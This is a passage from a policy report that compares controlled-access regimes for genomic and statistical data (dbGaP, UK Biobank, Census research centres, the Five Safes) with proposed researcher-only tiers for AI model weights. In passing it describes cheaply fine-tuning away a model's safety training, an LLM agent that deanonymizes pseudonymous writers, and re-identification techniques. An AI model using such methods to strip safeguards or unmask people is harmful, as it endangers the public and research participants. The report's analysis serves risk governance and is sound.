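# Controlled access to genomic and statistical data as a template for restricting AI model weights

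## What controlled access is, and the regimes examined here

Under controlled access, the holder of sensitive material releases it only to named applicants whose project and institution the holder has approved. Genomic archives, medical research collections and national statistical offices use this system for records that researchers need in full detail but that could harm people if anyone could download them. Since at least 2023, writers on AI policy have suggested similar controls for the most capable AI models.

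An economist studying what happens to workers after a factory closes has to follow the same workers from year to year. A geneticist looking for the variants behind a disease has to see each person's DNA alongside that person's diagnosis. Published averages are not enough for either study. Both need participant-level data, meaning records with one row or one file per person, which statisticians call microdata.

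Those same rows could hurt the people they describe, since an employer or insurer could look someone up in them. For this reason, the US Census Bureau, which also holds such records on businesses, promises its respondents confidentiality. The Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) adds that if confidential records got out, even by accident, fewer people would probably cooperate with later surveys, which would harm research too.

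Removing names does not always prevent identification. De-identified data are participant-level data without names and other direct identifiers, but a birth date, a home district and a rare illness may together fit only one person. Re-identification means working out who a de-identified record belongs to. Some data are difficult to de-identify at all, such as a set of radiology images showing patients' faces that was recently added to dbGaP, the American genomic archive described below.

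Holders therefore look for something between publishing the records and withholding them. An applicant describes a project to a data access committee, which approves or refuses the request for the dataset. The applicant's institution signs a data use agreement, a contract that sets out what the recipients may do with the records. The holder then either lets the researcher download a copy or opens an account on a secure platform (also called an "enclave" or "trusted research environment"), where researchers analyse data without taking it away. Some holders also offer a lighter tier, registered access, in which users prove their identity and accept general terms once, and nobody reviews their individual projects.

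### Three regimes

The Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive of studies that link people's genes to their traits and illnesses. The National Center for Biotechnology Information, part of the National Library of Medicine, has run it since 2007. NIH expects the scientists it funds to deposit large-scale human genomic data in such a repository, and the estimates in its *Supporting Statement A* (2026) add up to roughly 1,100 study registrations a year. dbGaP's staff divide each study's participants into consent groups of people who agreed to the same uses of their data. A researcher applies for particular groups, an official of the researcher's institution countersigns, and a committee of federal employees checks the proposed research against what the participants agreed to. According to dbGaP's instructions for applicants, an approved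 investigator can then download the files. Approval lasts one year, after which the investigator must renew it or close the project. About 1,120 investigators submit some 4,430 requests in an average year. Several NIH repositories that hold no genomic data now also use dbGaP's application system.

UK Biobank is a charity that follows the health of 500,000 British volunteers. Its data total about 30 petabytes and include genetic data, blood proteins, lifestyle surveys, hospital records, and brain, heart and bone scans of more than 100,000 participants. The charity opened the collection to researchers in 2012. By September 2025, according to UK Biobank's *Report and Financial Statements*, more than 22,000 researchers in over 60 countries had used it in around 5,000 projects and published 18,000 papers. By default, researchers use the data on a secure cloud platform, which has about 3,000 users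 each month. Rory Collins, the chief executive, writes that for many researchers access "is now almost a necessity", which suggests that a refusal or suspension would seriously hamper their work. These figures predate the data incident of April 2026, which is discussed with the other breaches below.

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are secure rooms, most of them at American universities, where outside researchers can work with confidential government records. The Census Bureau runs them with its partner institutions and counted 37 in February 2026, on its page *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. The records come from censuses and surveys of households and businesses, files that link employers to employees, and administrative data from federal and state agencies. Seven federal partners supply data directly, including the Federal Reserve Board, the National Center for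 Health Statistics and the statistics division of the tax service, according to the Bureau's list of *Partner and Collaborating Agencies*. Outside researchers have completed or are working on more than 600 projects with the Bureau's own microdata, according to a Bureau page last revised in April 2025.

Under Title 13 of the US Code, only sworn officers and employees may examine individual census returns, as the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) explains. The Bureau makes the Centers possible by swearing in outside researchers. They receive Special Sworn Status for a specific approved project and face the same penalties for disclosure as the Bureau's own staff. No census or tax files are stored in the Centers. Researchers use terminals without hard drives, connected to the Bureau's servers, and have no e-mail or internet while they work. Under the Census Bureau's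 *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, some may also work from home, but newcomers must begin their first project in a Center, and an administrator inspects the home workspace by video at least once a year.

These regimes differ most in whether the researcher gets a copy of the data. An approved dbGaP user has a copy on a computer that NIH does not control, while a user of the Research Data Centers never gets one. UK Biobank keeps its data on a platform by default and is now testing a scheme to let outside organisations host the data in environments with equivalent controls.

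### Model weights and the proposed tier

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers spend heavily on computing to find them, but the result is a file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A model is "open-weight" if its developer posts that file for anyone to download. Otherwise, the developer usually hosts the model, keeping the file on its own computers and letting customers send requests over the internet.

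A developer that hosts its model can still intervene after release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list six ways to do so: monitoring use, limiting its rate, investigating abuse, cutting off a customer, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model. These measures work because every request passes through the developer's machines. None of them works on a downloaded copy, which runs on the recipient's own hardware. The recipient can also duplicate the file perfectly and pass it on without the developer finding out.

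Safeguards inside a model give little protection once its weights are public. Training adjusts the weights so that the model refuses dangerous requests, and more training can undo this. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. In their view, a safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about the altered versions that other people make from it. Licence terms do not reliably prevent misuse either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Chinese users put Meta's models to military purposes although the licence forbade it. They write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Publishing a person's genome is just as irreversible, which is one reason why people who think about restricting weights look to genomic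 archives.

A weights tier is a level of access to model weights, set by how dangerous the model's capabilities are judged to be. The tiers range from weights anyone may download to weights nobody outside the developer may have. The proposal is for a middle tier open only to verified researchers. The developer or a public body would keep the weights off public repositories. Researchers would prove their identity and affiliation, explain why their work needs the weights, and accept conditions. They would then receive either a copy or permission to work on one that the developer or public body keeps.

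Some research requires access to a model's weights. A person who exchanges text with a hosted model sees only its inputs and outputs. Interpretability research, which studies the computations in between, often requires the weights, as *Beyond Release* (2025) notes. Testing whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate retraining on a private machine also requires them.

Proposals for controlled access to model weights go back several years. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) proposed "gated downloads" of model components for identified developers, and suggested that giving weights only to researchers whose work requires them would reduce the risk of leaks. It also recommended putting a unique fingerprint in each copy where feasible, which might let a developer trace a leaked file to its source. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think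 tank, want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Their plan includes downloads for verified researchers, modelled on dbGaP and UK Biobank. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) places gated and researcher-only access between a closed service and full publication.

Toh and Jain, writing for the SAFE AI Foundation, divide models somewhat differently, into three tiers named for learning, exploration and frontier work. They place gated downloads in the upper part of the middle tier, for models that are capable but below the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, through hosted interfaces or structured agreements, with full logging. Özcan and colleagues see tiers mainly as a way to share more capable models under the right conditions, whereas Toh and Jain would keep frontier weights out of general circulation.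 The papers also differ in emphasis on who should run the tiers. Toh and Jain want regulators or national AI safety institutes to do it, because nobody would check developers' judgement if they assigned their own models to tiers.

The proposal is most specific in biology. Some AI models work on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives a reason to treat them separately: they cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model. The review therefore recommends tiers that run from open weights through vetted-researcher access to closed services. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools in January 2026. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes software built along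 those lines, summarises the framework's principle as access that depends on both the tool's risk and the user's verified legitimacy. The software can accommodate a legitimacy check, but no working authority yet exists to decide who is legitimate.

Data access regimes are attractive as a precedent mainly because they already have authorities that decide who gets access. Checking applicants is hard, and *Beyond Release* warns that anyone who offers outsiders limited access to a closed model must find a fair way to decide who qualifies. NIH's committees already make such decisions thousands of times a year, under written rules and with a university's signature on each request. *Beyond Release* also mentions the Five Safes, a framework that statistical agencies use to plan access to data, as an existing way to manage researchers' access.

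A second attraction is that controlled-access designs already exist for data that people fear could help someone cause harm. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes secure platforms for the most hazardous biological data used to train AI. Approved users would bring their code to the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Much of this comes from medical research platforms, but the proposal adds a check for dangerous sequences and laboratory protocols to the usual check for private information.

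The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, though it advised the government to build the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them. *Beyond Release* cautions that gatekeepers who give access to people in fields they consider important may shut out contributions that nobody foresaw, a risk in any system of vetting. Toh and Jain concede that a restricted tier would reduce some benefits of open weights, such as private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages and independent audits. Whether restricting weights is worth these losses depends partly on how well controlled access works in practice, and the data regimes have a long record on that.

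The following sections cover the problems of running a regime in the order a holder meets them. They start with deciding which harm the controls should prevent, planning the controls as a set, and sorting the material into tiers. The next sections cover the review of applications, the agreements and penalties that bind recipients, the choice between downloads and a secure platform, and the checks on what leaves a platform. They are followed by sections on ending access, finding out about breaches, and paying for the regime. The report then describes how developers have shared restricted weights so far and tests each feature on model weights.

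## Which harm the controls must prevent: lost privacy or misused capability

Genomic archives and statistical agencies restrict their records to protect the people the records describe. Developers restrict model weights to prevent misuse of the model, which could harm people the weights contain no information about. This difference affects how many leaks can occur before the controls fail and what reviewers should look for in an access application.

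| Question | Participant-level data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers? | The people in the records, and sometimes their relatives | Mostly strangers, such as the users of a hacked hospital network |
| Who does the harm? | Anyone who can link a row to a name and gains by it, such as an insurer, an employer or an acquaintance | Someone with a harmful aim who would fail, or go more slowly, without the model |
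| How many copies must escape? | One copy exposes every row, but the attacker needs outside facts about each target | One, if it reaches a capable misuser |
| How does the harm grow? | Person by person, plus a wider loss of trust | With the ability of the model and of the misuser, so one misuser may injure many people |
| How fast does the danger fade? | Slowly, and some of it grows | When defences improve, or when anyone can download an equally capable model |
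| Whose consent is at stake? | The participants', who agreed to certain uses | Nobody at risk has agreed to anything |

Model weights can pose a privacy risk too, since a model trained on participants' records may reproduce them, but the proposals for a controlled-access tier for weights are mainly about misuse.

### How someone re-identifies a record

In the 1990s an insurance body in Massachusetts gave out medical claims data on 135,000 patients. Someone bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20, matched the two files by date of birth, postal code and sex, and found the hospital record of the state's governor. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) recounts the case. The attack needed a combination of facts that fitted only one person and a second file that tied those facts to a name.

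Without the second file, an attacker usually cannot tell whose record they are looking at. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* gives the example of an insurer who finds a published row for a woman born in 1963 with a blood-sugar reading of 7.2. The insurer cannot tell which of its customers she is. Even if it knows that a customer born in 1963 took part in the study, several rows may fit her. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, describe two other ways a patient could be identified. An attacker may come across a name that the de-identification software missed, or may work out how the holder turned patient numbers into codes.

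Combinations of facts that fit only one person are common. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019) that fifteen demographic facts would be enough to correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. An attacker would still have to know those fifteen facts about the target.

Data holders therefore withhold the rarer facts or make them less precise. UK Biobank withholds rare occupations, unedited clinical notes and the hospital to which a participant was admitted, according to its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), which followed the data incident of April 2026. It also blurs the faces in brain scans, and researchers who ask for home locations get them to the nearest square kilometre, or ten kilometres where few people live.

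A holder cannot blur a genome in this way without spoiling it for research. UK Biobank regards the practical risk as small, because an attacker would need a second, named sequence from the same person. A relative's DNA can sometimes serve instead, as Gymrek, McGuire and colleagues (2013) showed in *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference*. In most societies a son receives both his surname and his Y chromosome from his father, and people researching their family trees had posted Y-chromosome markers online beside their surnames. The team took the same markers from an unnamed genome and searched for the closest match in two free genealogy databases, which held about 135,000 records.

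They first tried the method on 911 men whose surnames they knew, and estimated that it would give the right surname for about 12% of white American men, a wrong one for 5% and no answer for the other 83%. A birth year and home state typically match about 60,000 American men, but adding the surname cut the median list to 12. They then chose ten genomes from a public collection of Utah families. Five of the surname matches led them to the donors and, through published family trees, to nearly 50 people in three families. Tracing each family took one person three to seven hours.

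Those families were easier targets than most, because many people in their community research their ancestry. The genomes were also open to anyone, so the result supports controlled access, which Gymrek and colleagues mention as a possible remedy. NIH responded by hiding participants' ages in its open databases, according to Scientific American's *A Hacked Database Prompts Debate about Genetic Privacy*.

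Genealogy databases have kept growing. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* estimates that a database covering only 2% of a population would give nearly everyone in that population a match with a third cousin or closer relative. Other ways of identifying a person from a genome work badly. In *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images*, researchers tried to match genomes to public photographs of faces. Few of the top matches were right, even when the researchers knew the person's actual physical traits.

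### How often it happens

El Emam and colleagues searched for every re-identification attack published up to October 2010, excluding attacks on genomic data, and found fourteen. On average the attackers identified about a quarter of the records, with a plausible range of 5% to 48%. Most of the attacks were small, and only two used data that the holder had de-identified to a recognised standard. In one of those two, which used health data, the attackers identified 0.013% of the records. Researchers seldom publish attacks that fail, and malicious attackers have no reason to announce their successes, so the published rates could be too high or too low.

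Evidence of actual harm is scarcer still. Ford and colleagues knew of no British patient who had been harmed by the sharing of health data. They also cite an American study that found no instance of re-identification or harm from 2019 to 2021, a period in which hackers and careless staff exposed more than 90 million health records. But such a search can find only harms that someone has traced to their source, and a person rejected by an insurer may never learn why.

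UK Biobank's Oversight Committee knows of no case in 14 years of access in which someone re-identified a participant without the participant's active cooperation. The mention of cooperation refers to a test by *The Guardian* in March 2026, after researchers had accidentally posted UK Biobank files online, including one with hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. A volunteer told a reporter her month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, and the reporter used them to find her diagnoses, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).

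UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), replied in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the participant had supplied the facts herself. Rocher and Morley answer in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that both facts were easy to know and that individual records in such data are often unique. Their argument is stronger on this point, since a relative or a colleague could have known as much about her as the reporter did. But a test on one volunteer shows only that re-identification is possible, not how often it would succeed.

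The Committee treats the question as open. It describes a "lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on re-identification, and wants outside experts to study the risk, including from the newest AI models. The clean record covers only known cases, so it does not measure how likely a determined attacker is to succeed.

AI has made it easier to re-identify people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that identified Hacker News users and participants in an interview study from pseudonymous text, a job that would take a human investigator hours. The method picks out revealing details, searches for people who fit them, and reasons over the best candidates. These people had written a lot of text, whereas UK Biobank withholds unedited notes, so the same success rate would not carry over to its tables. Even so, records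 that were safe when released may not stay safe. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, the cancer researcher Charles Swanton asks UK Biobank to review the risk repeatedly, not just once.

A leak can also do harm even if nobody uses it to identify anyone. Rocher and Morley describe care.data, a planned central database of English medical records, which collapsed in 2016 after privacy fears led 1.5 million people to opt out. When that happens, researchers have less data, and future patients are worse off.

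### What a holder of weights could do

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it unmonitored and train away its refusals, so the controls should be designed around the harm that the least scrupulous holder could do only with the unrestricted model. Researchers call this added capability "uplift", and most public measurements of it come from biology.

Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI help. The two groups were similarly inexperienced, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30 on a scale of laboratory experience. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of tasks.

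Novices who worked at a computer gained far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI access reached over 17% accuracy, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The one exception was a set of long virology questions, on which the two groups scored about the same. The two experiments are compatible if AI gives beginners knowledge and code but not hands-on skill. That limit would do little to prevent hacking, which is done entirely on a computer.

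Neither result settles how dangerous today's models are. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the company's risk threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Trials of novices also measure an average. Averages are useful for privacy, where harm adds up person by person, but the worst harm from model weights may come from the single most able misuser.

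### Removing the dangerous part before release

De-identification reduces the harm a leaked file can do. The nearest counterpart for weights is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because someone who has the weights must first find the missing knowledge elsewhere.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed 9.5 points of a gain of more than 57.

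The effect may have been so small because hacking ability is harder to separate from useful skills than names are from genomic data. Geneticists rarely need participants' names, so a data holder can delete them with little harm to research. Hacking ability overlaps heavily with programming ability, which customers want, and finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether one means to repair it or exploit it. Separation may be easier in biology, because some hazardous data concern a few dangerous pathogens that most biologists never study.

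Outside information can defeat both the de-identification of data and the removal of material from a model. A voter list can put a name back on a hospital record, and someone who holds a model's weights may supply what its developer left out. Data holders allow for this, and Ford and colleagues treat de-identification as one layer among several, alongside vetting, contracts and secure platforms. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so no access control keeps people from restoring what it removed.

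### Whether different harms make data regimes a poor template

One objection to using data controls as a template for model weights is that data can leak without causing serious harm. Researchers have repeatedly posted UK Biobank files online by accident, but the charity knows of no participant whom a stranger has identified. Someone who obtains a leaked table must do further work on a particular person before it causes harm, while someone who obtains a leaked model can use it immediately.

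Suppose each of *n* recipients has a chance *p* of losing its copy in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy escapes is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of an escape each year is 18% with twenty recipients. With 1,500, roughly the number of institutions that UK Biobank once allowed to download its data, an escape is practically certain. That risk might be acceptable for a genomic archive, but it is unacceptable for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

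Controls on model weights also can't rely on consent. A dbGaP committee can compare a request with what participants agreed to, and participants can withdraw, as 158 had confirmed they would by 22 May 2026 after the UK Biobank incident. The people a misused model would endanger have given no consent that could guide a committee, and they have no way to withdraw. Reviewers of requests for weights would have to judge the danger to the public directly.

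Stopping copies would not be enough either. An approved user who never takes the weights off a secure platform could still get dangerous help from the model and remember it or write it down. The holder of the weights would have to monitor how people use the model as well as where the file goes.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that holders of data and holders of model weights must both stop approved recipients from passing copies on. The April 2026 incident supports them. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, identifies the core problem as data moving beyond approved research, not sharing as such. In one case a postgraduate used a registered colleague's login to export the data, and in another a temporary employee got in through a researcher's account. Neither route depended on what the files contained. A university laboratory with access to restricted weights would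 also have temporary staff and people who use each other's passwords.

The reply covers careless and dishonest insiders, where the experience of data regimes applies directly, but it is weaker against professional thieves. The Oversight Committee notes that state and other hackers have attacked healthcare organisations. Hacking played no part in its own incident, but valuable weights would probably attract more attention from hackers than health surveys do.

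The two regimes would also need to last for different lengths of time. A genome stays informative throughout the lives of its owner and the owner's children, so an archive has to plan for decades. Restricting a set of weights protects the public only until anyone can download an equally capable model, and Moonshot's jump from 33% to 81% in one generation, even after the removal, suggests this may not take long. A developer might therefore need to keep weights confidential for a few years at most, but could tolerate far fewer leaks in that time than a data archive can.

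## Planning the controls with the Five Safes

Once a holder knows which harm it wants to prevent, it has to decide how much to rely on vetting people, securing the computing environment, and removing detail from the records. Many statistical agencies and health archives plan this with the Five Safes, a framework that describes an access regime by its projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

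*The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces the framework to a proposal made in early 2003 to the board of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's national statistical office. The proposal was for a laboratory where academics could analyse sensitive microdata under controlled conditions, and it grouped the protections under four headings: projects, people, settings and outputs. ONS added "data" in about 2007 so that the framework could also cover partly or fully de-identified files, including those it releases to the public. The name "Five Safes" dates from 2013. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016) gave the first detailed account of how to use the framework.

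### Five questions with graded answers

Desai and colleagues pose a question for each of the Five Safes. For "safe projects", the holder asks whether this use of the data is legally and ethically appropriate. The holder can check nothing, record who the users are, go through a list of legal and ethical requirements, or have experts examine each justification. Stricter checks reduce the holder's own risk but may block valuable research, a loss that Desai and colleagues say public bodies rarely consider.

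"Safe people" concerns whether the holder can trust researchers to behave properly. The holder might accept anyone, rely on a signed licence, or require training. Desai and colleagues report that most misuse by academics is accidental, and that most of the rest comes from researchers who ignore rules they find inconvenient. They therefore trust training more than job titles or long publication lists, for which they know of no hard evidence.

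"Safe data" concerns how easily someone could recognise a person from the records themselves. One British scheme sorts datasets into five classes, from most to least identifiable. The first contains names and addresses, and the second contains official numbers. The third contains revealing combinations of details, such as postcode, age and occupation. The fourth has only occasional striking cases, such as a 109-year-old man in Brussels. The fifth has no identifiers or extreme values in any small table.

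"Safe settings" concerns how much the place or system where people work limits unauthorised use, from an open download to a supervised room. "Safe outputs" concerns whether published results could identify someone. The data holder can give researchers guidance and rely on them to follow it, or check every result before release.

Each of the Five Safes is a scale, so the word "safe" is misleading. Desai and colleagues call safety "a measure, not a state", and a dataset that scores very badly under "safe data" may still be suitable for research if the other controls are strong.

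Desai and colleagues want data holders to judge each of the Five Safes separately and then look at all five together. Suppose an agency must decide whether epidemiologists may use a dataset, and someone answers that it depends on the computer system. Desai and colleagues reject that answer because the ethics of a study do not change with the technology. The agency should decide whether the study is appropriate, assuming everything else is in order. If it then finds that it has no secure system, it refuses the plan as a whole without changing its view of the study.

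The five dimensions are judged jointly, so stricter control in one can make up for looser control in another. Desai and colleagues compare them to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, an image borrowed from Steve McEachern of the Australian Data Archive. Several combinations of settings can be acceptable, and setting one control higher than necessary usually costs money. ONS, for example, offers the same Quarterly Labour Force Survey in many forms, from public tables to detailed records in its own laboratory.

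Desai and colleagues would settle the other controls before deciding how much detail to remove from the data. Vetting, secure systems and output checks take time and money but leave the research possible, whereas removing detail loses some of the information the researcher wanted. Ritchie and Tava's *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* argues that the choice of project deserves special status because it raises the main question, whether the benefit to society outweighs the loss of privacy, and the other four headings are ways of putting the answer into practice.

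### A public file and a secure room

The US Census Bureau publishes samples of individual responses to its American Community Survey, which anyone can download. It cannot know who downloads a file, why they want it or where they keep it, so the file has to be safe even with the worst user the Bureau can imagine. To make it safe, the Bureau publishes only small samples, of 1% and 5%. Public files also tend to leave out fine geographical detail and unusual values.

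In a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, the Bureau can give researchers records with the detail left in. Suppose an economist wants to know how wages changed in one county after its largest employer closed. A public file would probably not identify the county, or would contain too few of its workers. In the Center, the economist can work with the full records on a terminal that has no drive to copy them to. If a resulting table has a cell that describes a single firm, the reviewer can block the table before it leaves. Vetting makes it less likely that anyone will try to misuse the records, but the room and the review stop a file from getting out, by accident or on purpose.

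Green and Ritchie have graded these arrangements in general terms. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) also grades them, and its examples include the Census Bureau's files and Centers. Both sets of grades show how much control the holder has.

| | Public file: Green and Ritchie | Public file: Bailie and Gong | Secure room: Green and Ritchie | Secure room: Bailie and Gong |
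|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Very low | High | High |
| People | None | Not applicable | High | High |
| Settings | None | Very low | High | Very high |
| Data | Very high | Low | Minimal | Low |
| Outputs | None | Very high | High | High |

The teams nearly agree about the secure room, but they put the public file's protection under different headings. Green and Ritchie treat the file as data that the agency has heavily altered, while Bailie and Gong treat it as an output that the agency makes from confidential records and releases directly to the public. Both teams understand the file in the same way, and the disagreement does no harm here. But it shows that two careful assessors can fill in the same form differently, so a list of grades means little without the reasons behind it.

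A licensed download falls between these extremes. The Australian Bureau of Statistics lets registered users download what it calls Basic Microdata to their own computers. It can't supervise them there, so it restricts the detail in the files.

### Who uses it

Green and Ritchie list the statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway among the bodies that formally describe their secure platforms using the Five Safes. France's secure data centre applied the headings to its existing arrangements to make them easier to compare with other countries'. The Australian Bureau of Statistics reorganised its whole access strategy around the framework in 2015. Australia's federal data-sharing law of 2022 turned the five headings into "data sharing principles".

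In the UK, Chapter 5 of Part 5 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* covers the sharing of public authorities' data for research. The UK Statistics Authority accredits the researchers, their projects and the "processors", the organisations that de-identify the data and provide access to it, according to its *Digital Economy Act* page. Green and Ritchie see the Five Safes in this design because the law provides for checks on people, projects, settings and outputs, and data holders set the level of detail in the data to suit those checks.

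The UK Statistics Authority's *Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria* (closing date 23 October 2026) gives an example of such checks. Researchers would need a degree that included research methods, or two years of applied research experience. They would also have to complete training in handling data, sign a declaration and agree to appear on a public register. Their accreditation would last five years, but each project would need separate accreditation.

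The National Health Service (NHS) in England has adopted the framework for its secure platforms, which it calls secure data environments. The UK government's *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022) groups twelve guidelines under the five headings. These platforms are to be the default route to NHS data for research, and staff must check everything that leaves them, including code. The government also promised to set up an accreditation process. Jefferson and Smith counted around 100 secure health data environments across the UK in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (May 2026), and wrote that no mandatory standards bound them. Both work for Health Data Research UK, a national research institute.

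### Whether the framework gives false assurance

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) wrote *Not fit for Purpose* while Australia was preparing to put the framework into law. They argue that it sets no objective standard for any of the five headings. An organisation can declare its data safe even when anyone with a second file could re-identify the people in it, and nothing in the framework favours strong technical methods over weak ones. For many releases they prefer differential privacy, which adds measured random noise so that published results barely depend on whether any one person is included. They also say that the framework encourages box-ticking and a single assessment at the start, although the danger grows as other datasets appear. They think the word "safe" makes matters worse, because an official will approve a "safe" release more readily than a "low-risk" one.

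Green and Ritchie reply that Culnane and colleagues attack a straw man by treating "safe" as an absolute standard when the framework uses it as a scale. They admit that organisations can misuse the framework. One British government body calls itself "Five Safes compliant", which they consider meaningless. But they blame this misuse on the people applying the framework.

Green and Ritchie also defend the framework's lack of numerical measures. There is no common unit for comparing a good ethics review with a good firewall. Software can calculate the chance of re-identifying a record to many decimal places, but only after someone has guessed what the attacker knows, wants and can spend. Green and Ritchie worry that such figures look more reliable than they are. Bailie and Gong accept that the framework lacks measures. They add that differential privacy covers only parts of "data" and "outputs",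 and does not help a data holder decide who should have access or for what purpose.

This is a fair answer to the demand for a single score. It is less convincing on the concern about false assurance, because a scale without reference points lets a holder grade itself generously, and a warning about misuse does not prevent that.

Culnane and colleagues' most damaging argument is about the trade-offs. They compare the framework to a house of cards, in which one failure can bring down the rest. For example, a dishonest person can describe a harmless project and then do something else, capture the screen on a remote platform, and get around the output check if researchers check their own outputs.

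Suppose, for illustration, that vetting misses one dishonest applicant in ten and that the technical blocks on a remote platform fail one time in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, one dishonest applicant in a hundred gets data out. But if every dishonest applicant who passes the vetting also knows how to get round the blocks, one in ten gets data out, and the blocks add no protection.

The framework's defenders have changed their position on whether its dimensions are independent. In 2016 Desai and colleagues headed one of their two precepts "Dimensions are independent", meaning that holders should be able to judge each one separately as far as possible. By 2023 Green and Ritchie insisted that the dimensions are not independent. They write safe use as *f*(people | setting, setting | people) rather than *f*(people, setting), because how people behave depends on the system they work in,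 and how well the system works depends on them. This is close to what Culnane and colleagues had argued. A holder can still trade one control against another, but only after checking whether the same person or mistake could defeat both.

### UK Biobank's answers

UK Biobank describes its access model under the five headings in an annex to its report on the April 2026 incident. Researchers receive de-identified data ("safe data") for approved health research in the public interest ("safe projects"), and UK Biobank vets all of them ("safe people"). For "safe settings", it cites its data use agreement, the Material Transfer Agreement, which has strict security requirements. For "safe outputs", it says it reviews all researchers' publications.

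The last two answers do not fit their questions. A contract forbids unauthorised use but does not physically limit it, and for twelve years researchers kept their downloads on computers that UK Biobank did not control. A review of publications covers the articles researchers submit, so it would not catch a file of records that someone exports to sell or carelessly uploads with analysis code.

UK Biobank explains that today's computing platforms did not exist when it opened the collection in 2012, and that it judged these practices to be the right balance at the time. That is reasonable for 2012. Its settings have been safer since 2024, because most new projects have had to use its secure platform. But that platform had no output checking when the data went on sale. Jefferson and Smith conclude that UK Biobank relied more on researchers' contractual obligations than on technical controls.

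Grading the controls honestly would have revealed the problem before any data leaked. UK Biobank's original access model relied on a contract in place of a secure setting and did not check results before they left. It therefore resembled Green and Ritchie's licensed download, for which they suggest heavily reduced data. UK Biobank did withhold or blur some details, but its files still held individual people's hospital diagnoses, which is closer to what a statistical agency keeps in a secure room. This supports Green and Ritchie's view that the fault lies in how organisations apply the framework. It also supports Culnane and colleagues, since nothing in the framework stopped UK Biobank from filling in all five headings with controls it already had.

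Two of the three exports in the incident went through accounts belonging to registered researchers, so a lapse by approved users let outsiders past the platform's login, much as the house-of-cards argument predicts. UK Biobank expects that output checking would make a repeat impossible. If so, a strong control on outputs can compensate for a failure by approved users, provided that the person who shares a password is not also the one who checks the files.

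Much therefore depends on who does the assessment, and Bailie and Gong point out that the Five Safes is a self-assessment. The campaign group medConfidential complains in *Annex 4*, its critique of UK Biobank, that nobody independent has assessed whether the charity meets the framework. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance on access to human genomic data that the government issued in July 2026 also centres on the Five Safes. Jefferson and Smith want independent accreditation for every secure platform that holds health data. Scotland already has accreditation arrangements for its own, called Safe Havens, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits platforms for non-health data under the 2017 Act.

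## Sorting material into tiers, from public files to restricted records

A holder can make several versions of the same collection and open each to a different group of people, as the UK's statistical office does with its labour force survey. It then has to decide how many tiers to have and which material goes into each. Statistical agencies have developed four tiers. Genomic archives began with two, and NIH has moved one kind of file from open to controlled access and back again.

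### The ladder in official statistics

The table follows the economist from the start of this report, who wants to know what happened to workers after a factory closed.

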